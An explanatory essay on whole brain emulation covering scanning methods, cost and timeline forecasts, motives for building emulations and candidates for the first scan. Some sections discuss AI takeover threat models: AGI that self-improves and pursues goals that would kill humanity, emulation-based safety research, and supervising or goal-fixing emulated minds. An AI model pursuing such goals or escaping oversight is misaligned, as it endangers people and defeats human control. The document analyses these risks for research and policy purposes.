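# The first whole brain emulations: how they might behave and how society might receive them

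## What is a whole brain emulation, and what is the transition period?

A whole brain emulation is a running computer model of one particular brain, which reproduces that brain's behaviour by reproducing its parts and the connections between them. Some writers call it an "upload" or "em". The emulation's original is the person whose brain it models. If the modelling went well, a human emulation would remember the original's childhood, hold the original's grudges and approach a new problem as the original would have. Nobody has built a whole brain emulation, and even the worm *C. elegans*, with about 300 neurons, still lacks a complete working model.

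Most debate about what emulations would do, and what would happen to everyone else, starts from the work of the economist Robin Hanson. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) argues that engineers could move a mind onto a computer without understanding it, much as a programmer can port software to a new machine. Cheap copying would then set off a population explosion and push wages down, he argues. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes the world he expects after that, in which emulations do nearly all the work.

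### Emulation, simulation and imitation

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom formally distinguished emulation from simulation in their 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation, and *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) adopted their distinction. A simulation can use any method to produce the same outputs as the real system, given the same inputs and starting conditions. An emulation must produce those outputs through the same internal chain of causes, at some chosen level of physical detail.

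The "chosen level" matters a lot because it determines how much biological detail the model includes. Neurons and synapses (the junctions between neurons) might be enough, or the model might also need individual proteins, hormones and the glial cells around neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues treat this as an open question for experiment.

One example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It would pick up the writer's style and opinions, and it might fool a friend for a while. But if asked about a childhood event that isn't in the diary, it would probably make something up, whereas an emulation would either find the memory or report that there was none. A diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. Adding emails and video would improve the imitation, but they are also only outputs of the brain.

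A model trained on brain data is not necessarily an emulation either. In November 2026, Stanford University announced a "digital twin" of the human brain, an AI model that its builders plan to train on about 14,000 hours of imaging from roughly 100 people, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). The scanners measure blood flow and magnetic fields too coarsely to show single neurons, and the model will represent human brains in general rather than any particular person's brain.

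The simulation by Lu and colleagues at Fudan University in China is a harder case. It had 86 billion neurons, the full human number, and they based its wiring on an MRI scan of one author's brain. Schons (2026) points out in *Building Brains on a Computer* that the scan was far too coarse to show individual connections, so the team had to guess them. The model has the right number of neurons and was, loosely speaking, copied from a particular person's brain, but there is no reason to expect it to remember anything.

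So how much does a model need before it qualifies? The report's web edition, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, sets a minimum. The model must

- contain at least 95% of the brain's neurons, across 95% of its volume (the original text asked for 90% of neurons);
- follow an accurate map of the synapses;
- distinguish types of cell;
- run on the timescale at which neurons fire.

A model that passes that test is only a candidate. Fidelity, which is how closely the model's behaviour matches what the original would have done, is a separate matter and comes in degrees.

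The research roadmap *Biostasis* (2024) describes a disagreement over whether an emulation would have experiences. Some people think the right computation would be enough, while others think the hardware would need the same physical interactions as a brain, which might mean special brain-like chips. Hanson sidesteps the dispute in his essay by arguing that an upload would have to act as if it felt things, because the original acted that way, and that many people would therefore believe that it did.

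### From a brain to a running program

The usual proposal begins with a preserved brain. One method, aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, fixes the tissue chemically and then stores it in the cold. This keeps the fine structure but stops all activity. Surgeons sometimes cool patients until the brain's electrical activity stops, and the review *Structural brain preservation* (2024) notes that these patients wake with their long-term memories and personalities largely intact. This is good evidence that lasting memories do not depend on continuous activity, but it does not show which structures hold them or whether a scan would capture those structures. Short-term memory is more fragile, so an emulation might lack memories of the last moments before preservation.

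The next stage produces the scan, a stored record of the brain's structure. Technicians cut the tissue into slices tens of nanometres thick, which destroys the brain, and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. A newer method, expansion microscopy, uses a polymer to swell the tissue to as much as twenty times its size, so that synapses are visible under ordinary light microscopes and dyes can mark particular proteins. The report's web edition estimates that the images of a human brain would fill 1 to 1.4 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes), half the report's original estimate.

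Software then traces every neuron from image to image and finds where each one touches the others. The finished map is called the connectome. The software sometimes breaks one neuron into pieces or fuses two into one. People have to find and fix these errors by hand, and for mammals this proofreading has been the most expensive part of the work.

A connectome is still only a wiring diagram. To make it run, modellers replace each neuron with equations. One of the simplest versions, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, tracks a single voltage V:

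τ · dV/dt = (V_rest − V) + R · I

Incoming current I raises the voltage V, which leaks back towards its resting value at a rate set by τ (R is the cell's resistance). When V crosses a threshold, the neuron fires and V resets. More elaborate models include the separate ion channels in the cell membrane. In either case, modellers have to find the right τ, R and threshold for each cell and the right strength for each synapse. The wiring diagram doesn't contain these values, so modellers adjust them until the model's activity matches recordings from living brains. Even a match can mislead, because quite different values sometimes produce much the same activity.

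The last step is to give the model a simulated or robotic body, which turns its motor signals into movement and speech and feeds sights and sounds back in. The body must also provide a substitute for the hormones that a real body sends to the brain. The synapses in the model must change with use as real ones do, or the emulation would never learn the name of anyone it met after the scan.

### Copying, saving, speed and editing

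Once the program runs, whoever controls the computer can do four things to an emulation that nobody can do to its original.

Hanson builds most on copying. An operator reads out the emulation's current state and writes it to a second machine. The two minds are identical for an instant, then diverge because different things happen to them. All the emulations that descend from one original make up a copy family, which Hanson calls a clan. He also expects many short-lived copies ("spurs"), each created for a single task and then ended or archived.

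Saving an emulation means storing its state as a backup. If the hardware fails, the operator restarts the emulation from the last save, and it loses only what it has lived through since then. An operator could also leave a saved emulation switched off for years.

An emulation's speed depends on its hardware. The speed-up is the ratio of its experienced time to outside time, and Hanson estimates in his book that the cost of running an emulation rises roughly in proportion to it. He treats a thousand times human speed as typical of his mature em world, but the first emulations could well run slower than humans. The Fudan model ran 65 to 119 times slower than life, and at that rate a day of experience would take two to four months. Its processors spent much of its running time waiting for messages from one another, so faster chips alone would not solve the problem.

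Editing is the most doubtful of the four, because a team that has ported a mind without understanding it does not know what to change. Hanson therefore allows for only a limited set of useful tweaks. But saving makes even crude editing more powerful. His 1994 essay imagines experimenters trying the equivalent of a psychoactive drug, looking at the result, and returning to the saved original to try something else. He did not recommend this, but he thought someone would do it if it worked.

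These are inferences from the fact that an emulation is software, and some are more certain than others. Copying and saving follow almost directly, since people already copy and save ordinary programs. Brain-like chips might be harder to read out, though, if emulation needed them. The speed estimate relies on many assumptions about future hardware, and what editing could achieve depends on brain science that does not exist yet.

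### The transition period

The transition period runs from the first working human emulation until emulations are numerous enough to shape the economy or politics. It has three rough stages.

At first there is one emulation, probably on a very large computer, and its developer (the company, state, research group or individual that built it) decides when it runs, whom it talks to and whether it is copied. Once there are a handful, it begins to matter who may be scanned, who may run an emulation and who may make copies. In the last stage there are many, and selection changes the typical emulation because some are copied far more than others. No agreed number separates these stages, but Hanson offers one marker in his book. He predicts that by the time about 1,000 humans have become emulations competing for jobs, and about as many useful tweaks exist, wages will have dropped close to the cost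 of the hardware.

"Few" here can mean few people scanned or few copies running. Hanson's essay describes the extreme case, in which "billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads" take nearly all the jobs. The transition would then be over even though only a few dozen people had been scanned. The reverse is also possible, with thousands of scans in storage and only enough hardware to run five.

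Which of these happens depends largely on how much a new scan costs compared with the computer needed to run the emulation. Hanson said the first few uploads would dominate if scanning was very expensive relative to copying, or if hardware was so cheap that even the earliest uploads ran very fast. On Schons's present-day figures, both scanning and hardware are expensive. He puts the first human connectome at about $100 billion and later ones at tens of billions each, and estimates that running a human-scale model with the simplest possible neurons would take some 20,000 graphics processors (GPUs). A second copy would need another 20,000 GPUs, while a second original would need the same number plus tens of billions of dollars for the map. If these proportions hold, and neither laws nor moral objections prevent copying, copies will outnumber originals from quite early on.

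### Where the technology stands

Zanichelli and colleagues followed five species, and their report and its web edition give the following picture.

| Species | Neurons | Wiring map | Single-neuron recording, best so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | complete, about ten datasets | about half the neurons |
| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | images of the whole brain, proofreading under way | about 80% of the brain |
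| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | complete for a female brain and a male nervous system | tens of thousands of neurons |
| Mouse | about 70 million | one cubic millimetre of visual cortex | about 1 million neurons |
| Human | about 86 billion | one cubic millimetre of cortex, mostly without proofreading | about 100 neurons at once from one probe, during surgery |

The human sample is less than a millionth of a brain. It contains about 16,000 cells, and the first release included only 104 that people had checked.

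Mapping has become much cheaper. The original worm connectome, published in 1986, cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, while recent projects on small animals cost about $100 per neuron. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025) projects a cost of about $1 per neuron by 2030. At that price, mapping the human brain's 86 billion neurons would cost roughly $86 billion. This projection is uncertain because the trend comes from small animals, and mammalian neurons are larger and more tangled. According to Schons, proofreading alone still costs about $1,000 per rodent neuron. To map a whole brain for $1 billion, the full cost would have to fall to about $10 per neuron for a mouse and one cent per neuron for a human.

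Estimates for mapping a mouse brain have fallen quickly. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, put imaging at $200–300 million and human proofreading at $7–21 billion, with up to 17 years of work. Schons now thinks about five years and $100 million could be enough, though elsewhere in the same essay he says the low hundreds of millions. His estimate relies on expansion microscopy, protein "barcodes" that give each neuron its own colour, and PATHFINDER, a tracing tool from Google Research that cuts proofreading about eightyfold. No one has yet mapped a whole mouse brain with any of these methods.

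Recordings of brain activity are in a worse state. No team has recorded every neuron of any animal's brain at once, not even the worm's, because the worm twists too much for the software to follow. The best optical methods record about a million cells about twenty times a second, which gives 20 million data points a second. Schons calculates that a whole human brain would require 17.2 trillion a second. Mapping is limited mostly by money, but recording also faces physical limits, because light scatters in tissue, electrodes damage the tissue they pass through, and a living brain can't be slowed down to match the microscope's speed.

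For any large brain, modellers will have to work out what neurons do from their structure and chemistry, and nobody yet knows how to do that reliably. Researchers plan to learn how structure and chemistry relate to function in small animals, where they can collect data on both, and then apply what they learn to mammals. A fruit fly model that reproduces part of the fly's feeding response is an early step.

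Schons expects the first human-scale models to be generic, without any individual's memories or personality, because researchers will almost certainly pool data from many brains to fill the gaps. Such a model might still talk and learn. Emulating a particular person would be a further achievement, and he declines to give a date for it.

### When might it happen?

Schons guesses that an accurate model of a fly-sized brain could arrive in three to eight years. If that works, he suggests a mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one in the late 2040s for tens of billions. The human figure is lower than his own estimate for the first human connectome at current prices, so he must be counting on further savings. He allows that costs could be ten times higher and that the human emulation could take another 20 to 50 years. He does not expect AI to shorten this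 dramatically, because much of the work is handling tissue, and chemistry limits how fast that can be done. The Allen Institute (2026), in *How far are we from human brain simulation*, also puts human emulation a few decades away, but its estimate is hardly independent, since one of its investigators co-wrote the report.

Neuroscientists at large expect a longer wait. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 of them in late 2024: 33 specialists in the physical basis of memory and 279 people with abstracts at a computational neuroscience conference. They asked for the years by which respondents were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that someone would have emulated each species. The median answers were:

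| Species | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

Even Schons's latest date for a human emulation, in the late 2090s, is earlier than the survey's midpoint. Part of the gap comes from the survey's definition of an emulation as a digital brain whose responses nobody could tell from those of the original biological brain, a much stricter standard than a generic model would have to meet. The survey also came before PATHFINDER. On the other hand, neuroscientists who do not work on emulation have less reason to be hopeful about it.

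Respondents also disagreed more than the medians suggest. The median probability that an ideally preserved brain would hold enough information to decode at least some long-term memories was 41%, but the answers clustered around 10% and 75%. For a full emulation from a preserved brain, the median was 40%, rising to 62% if scientists had also recorded from that brain while it was alive. Only about 8% of those invited responded, and expertise in memory made no clear difference to the answers. The dates are best read as a sign that informed people do not think the idea absurd but do not know when it will happen.

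### Evidence about something that does not exist

Nobody can observe an emulation yet, so claims about how one would behave must rest on indirect evidence. Hanson's *The Age of Em* assumes that emulations are cheap, then repeatedly applies standard results from economics, physics and other fields to build a detailed picture. This method has the advantage that readers can check each step, but the steps depend on one another, and the book usually assumes competitive markets with little regulation. That assumption may suit a world with billions of emulations, but it is a strange one for the first year, when one developer may own the only emulation.

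Models of animal brains come closest to a direct test, because they show whether copying a brain's structure also reproduces its behaviour. So far, researchers have used them to test feeding and grooming in flies, which are much simpler than loyalty or ambition. Surveys can record what experts expect or how the public feels about an imagined case, but those feelings may change when the case is real.

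There are also studies of living people in roughly similar situations. The surgical patients whose brain activity stopped are one example, closely relevant to the question of memory. Hanson's comparison with twins is looser. He says identical twins who grow up together differ more than those raised apart, and takes this as a reason to think that members of a large copy family would try to be different from one another. Perhaps they would, but two copies begin with the same childhood, so they lack the separate childhoods in which twins can become different.

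## Why would anyone build the first human emulations?

On Schons's figures, the first human emulation will cost tens of billions of dollars, so whoever pays for it will have a definite use in mind. Writers mostly discuss five uses: cheap skilled labour, survival after death, medicine and brain science, military or state advantage, and help with making AI safe. The purpose largely determines what the developer asks of the emulation, how long it runs and whether it can refuse. Nobody has yet had to set these terms for a human emulation, so claims about them are mostly inferred from what each kind of buyer would want.

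### Five reasons to build one

In his 1994 essay, Hanson argued that people would create emulations for their labour. Emulations would be productive workers, so there would be "big money to be made" in creating them, and some people would volunteer even if the scan destroyed their brains. Employers would want skills the original already had. In Hanson's example, someone offers to pay a contract lawyer for a copy of her. She accepts if she expects the copy to find its life worth living, and she might accept even if the copy starts out in debt for its own hardware. Some copies would run for years, while others would draft a single contract and then stop running.

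How free emulations would be depends partly on how docile they are. A critique of Hanson's book on the economics site Econlib (2016) argues that biological humans would stay in charge of politics and business if emulations were psychologically like robots, but that emulations would do terrible things if they were like humans. An employer who believed this would want human skill without human independence, and might scan only compliant people or keep emulations away from anything they could damage. Hanson's lawyer is in a much better position because she bargains before she agrees. An early worker's freedom would probably depend mainly on whether it could quit.

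Someone who pays for their own emulation wants to go on living. *Six wild ideas for perpetuating your mind* (October 2026) calls the technologists who pursue this and related schemes "mind savers". The emulation would have no job, and the developer would have promised to run it indefinitely. Hanson notes that backups would bring near-immortality to those who could afford it, but at early prices hardly anyone could. Renting 20,000 GPUs at about $2 an hour each costs $40,000 an hour, or some $350 million for a year of life at human speed. An operator could pause the emulation to save money, so a client who had paid to live indefinitely might run for only one week a year.

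This motive offers the most freedom in principle, because the client writes the contract. But the client will be dead by the time the contract needs enforcing, and the emulation may have no legal standing to enforce it. Hanson also expects emulations to fear theft, because a single stolen copy could become millions of illicit ones, tortured into working as slaves. An emulation worried about this might choose to live on secure hardware with few outside connections.

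A medical researcher would want to give an emulation a disease, treat it, and then return to the saved state to try a different treatment. Some runs would last minutes, while those for slow diseases would cover years of experience. The emulation's treatment could range from that of a patient in a clinical trial, who can withdraw, to that of a laboratory animal, except that it would understand what was happening. But medical research is the use that least requires a complete person. Researchers could answer many questions sooner, and with fewer objections, with a model of one brain region or of a generic human brain. Medicine may therefore fund much of the research without ever commissioning an emulation of a complete person.

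A government or army would want emulations for their speed, secrecy and loyalty. It might make code-breakers or weapons designers by copying one officer it already trusted. Anna Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, remarked that "Big Brother" could use saved copies to keep an emulation's goals fixed. The emulation would have to work for as long as the state wanted, so it would have less freedom than a conscript, who is eventually discharged. *Whole brain emulation*, a briefing from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, warns that people who neither age nor die could lock in a society's values for a very long time and, in the worst case, keep a totalitarian government stable.

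The fifth hope is that emulations of trusted people could work out how to make AI safe before anyone built a dangerous system. The emulations would need to run for subjective years and be free enough to tell their employers that a plan was bad. Their employers would have good reason to supervise them closely, since a fast team of emulated researchers could also be dangerous.

### Has AI already taken the jobs?

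The labour motive depends on an assumption that Hanson states under the heading "If A.I. Is Hard", that writing human-level software from scratch is one of the hardest design tasks people face. If so, computers would match the brain's power long before anyone knew how to program them to think, and engineers could copy a human mind into a computer before they could write one. Human intelligence would still be scarce and valuable, so a cheap way to copy it would be worth a great deal of money. Hanson later argued that ordinary AI would take centuries at past rates of progress, so emulation would arrive first even if it developed slowly.

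The essay also describes what happens if the premise is false. Hanson says that having loyal human-level AIs could be like owning a hundred slaves as skilled as yourself, and that there would be hardly any point in working except for pleasure. There would then be no need for emulated workers either.

Events in 2026 fit this second description much better. Hanson suggested that early emulations could write novels or do mathematics, because a worker with crude eyes and fingers could manage either. AI has reached mathematics before emulations. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, quotes the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who expects that if he ever proves another theorem, it will be for enjoyment or edification, not because anyone needs him to.

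Programming changed within months. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and said they would take another decade to work. Two months later he tried some newer ones and said he had never felt so far behind in his profession, according to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*. A researcher at METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, made forecasts for software engineering on 14 January 2026 that already seemed much too conservative to her the following month, as *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* reports.

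These are personal reactions, but AI abilities have also been measured. METR rates a task by how long a human expert would need for it, and an AI's "time horizon" is the length of task it completes half the time. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that this horizon is about 20 times longer on large software tasks with easily checked results than on METR's own tests, and considers more than 100 times plausible. Its author had expected a factor of about four. On tasks picked at random from the internal work of AI companies, though, the horizon is shorter than on METR's tests. People keep more of an advantage where nobody can quickly judge the quality of the work, as in a fair amount of contract law.

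That advantage may not last until the first emulation. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports forecasts from two guests on his podcast. Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029, and Daniel Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Schons's hopeful guess for a human emulation is the late 2040s, and the median answer from neuroscientists in the 2024 survey was 2125. Forecasts this far ahead are weak evidence, but even Erdil's median date is earlier than both dates for emulation.

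Cost supports the same conclusion. One sceptical estimate from 2026 assumes more realistic neurons than Schons's simplest case but requires a similar amount of hardware, 10,000 to 40,000 high-end AI chips for an emulation running at up to about five times human speed. If the hardware cost $40,000 an hour, each hour of the emulation's work would cost $8,000 to $40,000, depending on its speed, compared with about $200 for a senior professional. The same chips could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. Forecasters expected the world to have about 40 million such chips by the end of 2026, and 1% of them would be enough for 20 emulations.

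These are rough estimates, made with help from an AI model, but they would have to be wrong by a factor of 40 for the emulation to match the professional's hourly rate. Chips will get cheaper, but that will also lower the cost of running AI, so falling chip prices alone won't make emulations competitive with it.

Hanson told MIT IDE, a research group on the digital economy, that all humans would quickly have to retire if emulations were the first cheap human-level AI. That retirement may still come, but ordinary AI would cause it, and the jobs would be gone before emulations arrived. Emulations could still sell a particular person's identity. A company might want its founder's judgement after the founder's death, or an audience might want a certain singer. That market is small compared with all skilled work, but an employer who needs one particular person's willing cooperation can't simply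 replace them with a more obedient copy of somebody else.

Hanson has partly changed his view. In Info-Tech's *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)*, an interview in which he describes his book as ten years old, he says emulations are "not obviously" the first kind of AI we will get, though he still sees a "substantial chance" that they will be the first at human level. He says that in the last few years he has come to fear and maybe even expect that the future in the book will be delayed longer than he had hoped.

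He gives two modest reasons for still taking the scenario seriously. If the future deserves a hundred books, a scenario with a 1% chance deserves one of them, and he thinks emulations have at least that chance. Emulations are also easier to analyse than other AI, because much is known about how human minds behave and little about the vast range of other minds that people might build. These reasons justify studying emulations, but not expecting them soon. A "substantial chance" of their coming first is hard to defend on the 2026 evidence, unless AI progress stalls or governments stop it.

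### A stepping stone to safe AI

Emulations can help make AI safe only if they arrive in time and people can trust them, but they don't have to be cheaper than AI.

Salamon starts with the danger of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly whatever a human mind can. AGI could copy itself, speed itself up and improve its own design, and she argues that most goals it might pursue would kill us. She considers emulations better understood by comparison, because they would have human values. She acknowledges that human values have downsides, and illustrates them with a picture of soldiers marching.

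She did not think a world of emulations would last. Emulated researchers could design AGI faster than human ones. Experimenters could edit emulations by trial and error and copy whatever worked. A single copy family might take over, or competition might gradually remove the human values that made emulations attractive. She expected the world to end up with extinction, totalitarianism, or an explosion of machine intelligence, whether controlled or uncontrolled. She thought that going through a period of emulations first would probably improve the odds of a good outcome.

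Her main reason was that emulated researchers would have more time to work on safety. If one side in an arms race were four years ahead, as she says the United States was with the nuclear bomb, and its emulated researchers ran at a thousand times human speed, they would experience those four years as 4,000. Faster hardware would also speed up the researchers along with the AI programs they were testing, so the programs would not seem to them to get any faster.

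This argument depends almost entirely on the speed-up. At five times human speed, the upper limit in the sceptical estimate, a four-year lead provides 20 years of thought. At the speed of the Fudan simulation, the same lead provides between 12 and 22 days of thought.

Salamon was least certain whether anyone could make emulation come first. Emulation needs better hardware, better brain imaging and better computational neuroscience, all of which also help people build brain-like AI. She concluded only that the idea was worth investigating.

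80,000 Hours adds arguments for and against emulation from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Researchers would almost certainly emulate simple animals before humans, so society would get some warning. But emulations might be less intelligent than other forms of AI, so people would then build those anyway, and the world would have to survive two dangerous transitions. 80,000 Hours thinks work on emulation could be extremely valuable if other AI is very dangerous and the research makes emulation substantially more likely to come first. In 2026 the second condition looks very hard to meet.

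If AGI came first, the decisions that emulations were supposed to help with might be made before emulations arrived, even if AGI helped to build them. On the sceptical estimate, emulation would probably follow AGI by years. Even if AI could do all the thinking, the laboratory work would take 7 to 20 months if nothing went badly wrong. Finding out how neurons change as they learn would take 3 to 12 months, because each batch of lab-grown neurons needs one to three months to mature. Testing the whole method on a mouse would take another 2 to 4 months, and scanning a human brain 2 to 4 more.

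People also disagree about whether emulations would be easier to trust than other AI. 80,000 Hours suggests that they might be easier to understand, because people have so much experience with one another. Sceptics reply that engineers can inspect an AI model's internal states far more closely than anyone can inspect a person's, and that engineers will have put much more work into designing and testing the model. They also doubt that even a decent person would stay trustworthy in circumstances as strange as an emulation's. Familiarity with people would probably help most with spotting ordinary motives such as greed or resentment, and less with understanding an emulation whose brain model was subtly wrong.

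The sceptics go on to ask what $100 million spent on emulation before AGI would achieve. They assume that governments have halted further AI development, since otherwise emulations come too late to matter. Say the halt has a constant chance h of collapsing each month, emulations take T months to build, and the early money makes them ready Δ months sooner. The money helps only if the halt would have collapsed during those Δ months. The probability of that is about

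Δ · h · e^(−hT)

This is largest when h = 1/T, where it equals Δ/(eT). With T at 12 months and Δ at 0.3 months, the maximum is about 0.9%, but the sceptics use 0.3% as a more realistic figure. They multiply this by a 10% chance that emulations would be useful at all, a 10% chance that such a halt is politically possible, and the 10-percentage-point drop in the risk of catastrophe they expect if everything works. This reduces the risk by about three in a million. They conclude that $100 million is probably not well spent, though $10 million might be.

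Most of those inputs are guesses. If both of the 10% chances were 50%, the answer would be 25 times larger. But the formula does show that emulations help only in a narrow set of cases, where a halt lasts long enough for somebody to build them but is fragile enough for a head start of a few days or weeks to matter.

### Could the research itself do harm?

Salamon's worry about brain-like AI has grown into an argument that emulation research is harmful by default. Its supporters agree that a true human emulation would be very helpful, but they object to everything that comes before it.

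An emulation has many ingredients, including the brain's wiring, its types of cell, its fast electrical signals and the slow chemical changes behind learning. Researchers will master these at different times, so they will be able to emulate parts of a brain long before a whole person. Parts that are good enough to be nearly useful will contain some of what makes brains intelligent, and AI companies are better equipped than neuroscientists to exploit that. A company could greatly enlarge a model of a mouse's cortex and train it like any other AI, which would make it more capable without giving it human values. On this view, a project that gets between 5% and 95% of the way does damage that only complete success makes up for.

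Supporters of the argument have considered several ways round the problem and think that none of them works:

- A single secret project could do all the research, but it would need many people for many years, and something would leak.
- A team could copy a brain without trying to understand it, but in practice it would need partial models to test its methods.
- A team could leave out the slow chemistry of learning, but the result might be accurate for only about a minute, and existing AI is already about as useful as a one-minute human.
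- Machine learning could fill the gaps in the model, but it would fill them with something that works and need not be human. The emulation might match a person for 30 seconds and then drift into something stranger.

Some critics accept the argument against full emulation projects but want an exception for mapping connectomes. They say a wiring map records a brain at one moment and reveals little about how it learns. Scientists have already published tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex, so a complete map would add little about the cortex that an AI company could use. It could reveal much more about the small, varied groups of cells that produce drives such as loneliness and perhaps compassion, and understanding those cells might help people build a kinder AI. Opponents answer that a complete map also includes the cortex, and that publishing it would make partial emulations easier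 to build.

Another reply is that the leak hardly matters, because AI companies are advancing very quickly without any help from brain research. Either governments ban AI development and nobody can use the leaked ideas, or they don't and the companies succeed anyway. This assumes a ban would work, but it would be hard to enforce against small groups with new ideas. Emulation research would keep supplying those ideas while appearing to be medical research.

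Much of this depends on whether AI developers can still learn anything important from brains. Byrnes (2026), in *My AGI safety research*, believes they can, because human intelligence comes from a learning algorithm, centred on the cortex, that is more powerful than the large language models behind today's chatbots. Partial emulations could be dangerous if he is right. If he is wrong, the research is safer but less useful, because emulated researchers would have no important ability that AI lacked. This is a problem for anyone who hopes emulations will rescue humanity from AI. The rescue requires an ability that AI doesn't have, and the project would have to put that ability into a computer, where others could take it, before it had emulated a complete person who could use it well.

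### Who is working on it now

Fewer than 500 people in the world work specifically on brain emulation, and the field's funding is probably in the low tens of millions of dollars a year. By contrast, the company Flourish has raised $500 million, and one of its neuroscientists says it wants to collect brain data at several scales to help discover the brain's "core algorithm". Such an algorithm would be useful for building AI and would not require copying anyone. Opponents of emulation research have this kind of buyer in mind.

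Some people are interested in emulation because it might revive people whose brains have been preserved. One researcher who studies brain preservation says this is the main reason he cares about emulation. He expects such revivals only after some serious AI transitions, if humanity survives them. The delay matters much less to someone in storage than it would to an investor, so the survival motive holds even if advanced AI comes first.

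The most striking demonstration so far came in March 2026, when Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, showed a simulated fruit fly that walks, turns and grooms its antennae under the control of 139,255 model neurons and roughly 50 million synapses. The team wired the neurons according to a map of a real fly's brain and modeled them with simple leaky integrate-and-fire equations. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) describes the developers as unusually careful about what this proves. The model has no rules for changing its synapses, so the fly cannot form memories. A human emulation with the same gap might be of some use to a brain scientist, but it could not learn a new task for an employer, and a customer who had paid to go on living as an emulation would form no new memories.

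## Who would be scanned first?

All of these developers need a brain to start from, and the usual scanning method cuts it into slices. The first person scanned will therefore probably be already dead, about to die, or healthy but willing to die because they expect to carry on as the emulation. Nobody has had to make this choice yet, so any claims about the candidates rest on today's law and prices, and on surveys about imagined situations.

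### The preserved dead

The easiest brains to obtain are those already stored by cryonics organisations, which keep the dead at very low temperatures in the hope that someone will learn to revive them. *Comprehensive survey of United States internet users’ sentiments towards cryopreservation* (Gillett, Brame and Kendiorra, 2021) reports that about 400 people had been preserved and another 3,100 had arranged to be. In a footnote to his 1994 essay, Hanson suggested that many early emulations might be cryonics patients, if it were easier to get legal permission to dissect their brains and experiment on them. In another footnote, he advised patients to consider giving explicit permission.

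Permission is a difficulty because many of these people signed up for something else. In 2022 Max Marty surveyed 244 people involved in cryonics. Frozen Futures' *The Cryonics Survey of 2022, part 2* reports that about half of them thought an emulation made by destructive scanning would be them in the ways that matter. About 45% did not think a non-organic system could be conscious even in principle. Marty also asked them to imagine waking after 250 years and learning that someone had scanned their brain in storage and put the simulated mind to work running space probes. A third of those who found this plausible were very bothered by it. So a developer can't treat a cryonics contract as consent to emulation, let alone to work, and can no longer ask the patient.

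People who work in biostasis are keener. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 22 researchers, clinicians and others involved in preserving people. On average they gave a 62% chance that emulation would ever be technically able to revive people preserved by 2025, and most expected it to arrive before any other method of revival. Sixteen of the 22 at least leaned towards calling it genuine revival, and five leaned the other way. These are the views of a small group of enthusiasts recruited through the organisers' own contacts, and several of the people who wrote the survey work for preservation companies.

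One respondent pointed out that a faithful emulation would share its original's opinion of emulation, which should matter even to a developer who doesn't care about consent. Someone who had looked forward to being emulated would wake up pleased, while someone who thought emulation was death would probably be distressed to find out they were an emulation.

The condition of the tissue is another problem. On average, respondents gave a 38% chance that preservation is inadequate even under ideal conditions, and a 35% chance that the procedure fails through poor execution. Researchers have not yet preserved the fine structure of an entire human brain as well as they have in pigs. A team that had spent tens of billions of dollars would want better-preserved tissue than most of what is now in storage.

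These patients are also an unusual group. Cryonics Society's *13 Surprising Things We’ve Learned About Cryonicists* reports that about 85% of the people in Marty's survey were men, their average age was 43, and about 31% of their degrees were in computer science. Only about 55% had fully signed up. Marty found most of them through online communities, which may exaggerate the share of programmers. The people actually in storage are presumably much older than 43, since most people die old, and strokes or dementia will have damaged some of their brains beforehand.

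### The dying

A terminally ill volunteer can still give consent, and the preservation team can be at the bedside. But the law currently requires the team to wait until the heart has stopped and a doctor has declared death, even when the patient has chosen assisted dying. By then clots may be forming, which keep the preserving chemicals from reaching the whole brain. Researchers get better results with laboratory animals because they can start while the animal is deeply anaesthetised and its heart is still beating.

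Doctors seem fairly open to changing this. *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2026) surveyed 334 US physicians in October 2025. The survey described a patient who has taken the drugs for an assisted death, is unconscious, and has asked for preservation to start before the heart stops. In this case, 44% thought starting preservation early should be legal and 29% did not. More of them, 71%, would allow doctors to prescribe an anticoagulant beforehand purely to improve the preservation.

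The same physicians gave a median probability of 25.5% that a brain preserved within minutes, with its structure intact down to the synapses, would still hold enough information for revival. Neuroscientists in the 2024 survey were more hopeful. The physicians answered a paid questionnaire on a professional website, and two of the three authors work for organisations that preserve brains. The physicians were also judging what other people should be free to do, and nobody asked them to sign up themselves.

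Dying volunteers would be older and sicker than average, but in other ways they could be the most ordinary candidates, because people in every occupation get cancer. They would still differ from other patients in wanting more life and believing that emulation provides it. *Our Futures in Mind Uploading*, a study that used a website about two fictional uploaded characters, found that a growing number of people would upload if their body was dying. The volunteers' emulations would start out remembering months of illness, and perhaps saying goodbye to relatives who are still alive.

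### Volunteers in good health

Members of the research team understand the risks and need no recruiting. The Fudan team set a partial precedent by basing its simulation on a scan of one of its own members, but that was an MRI scan, which is harmless. With a destructive scan, the project would lose one of its experts, and the first attempt is the one most likely to fail. A team member who was already dying would be a much more likely choice. Such a person would be highly educated, would know exactly how the emulation worked, and would have a professional interest in declaring it a success.

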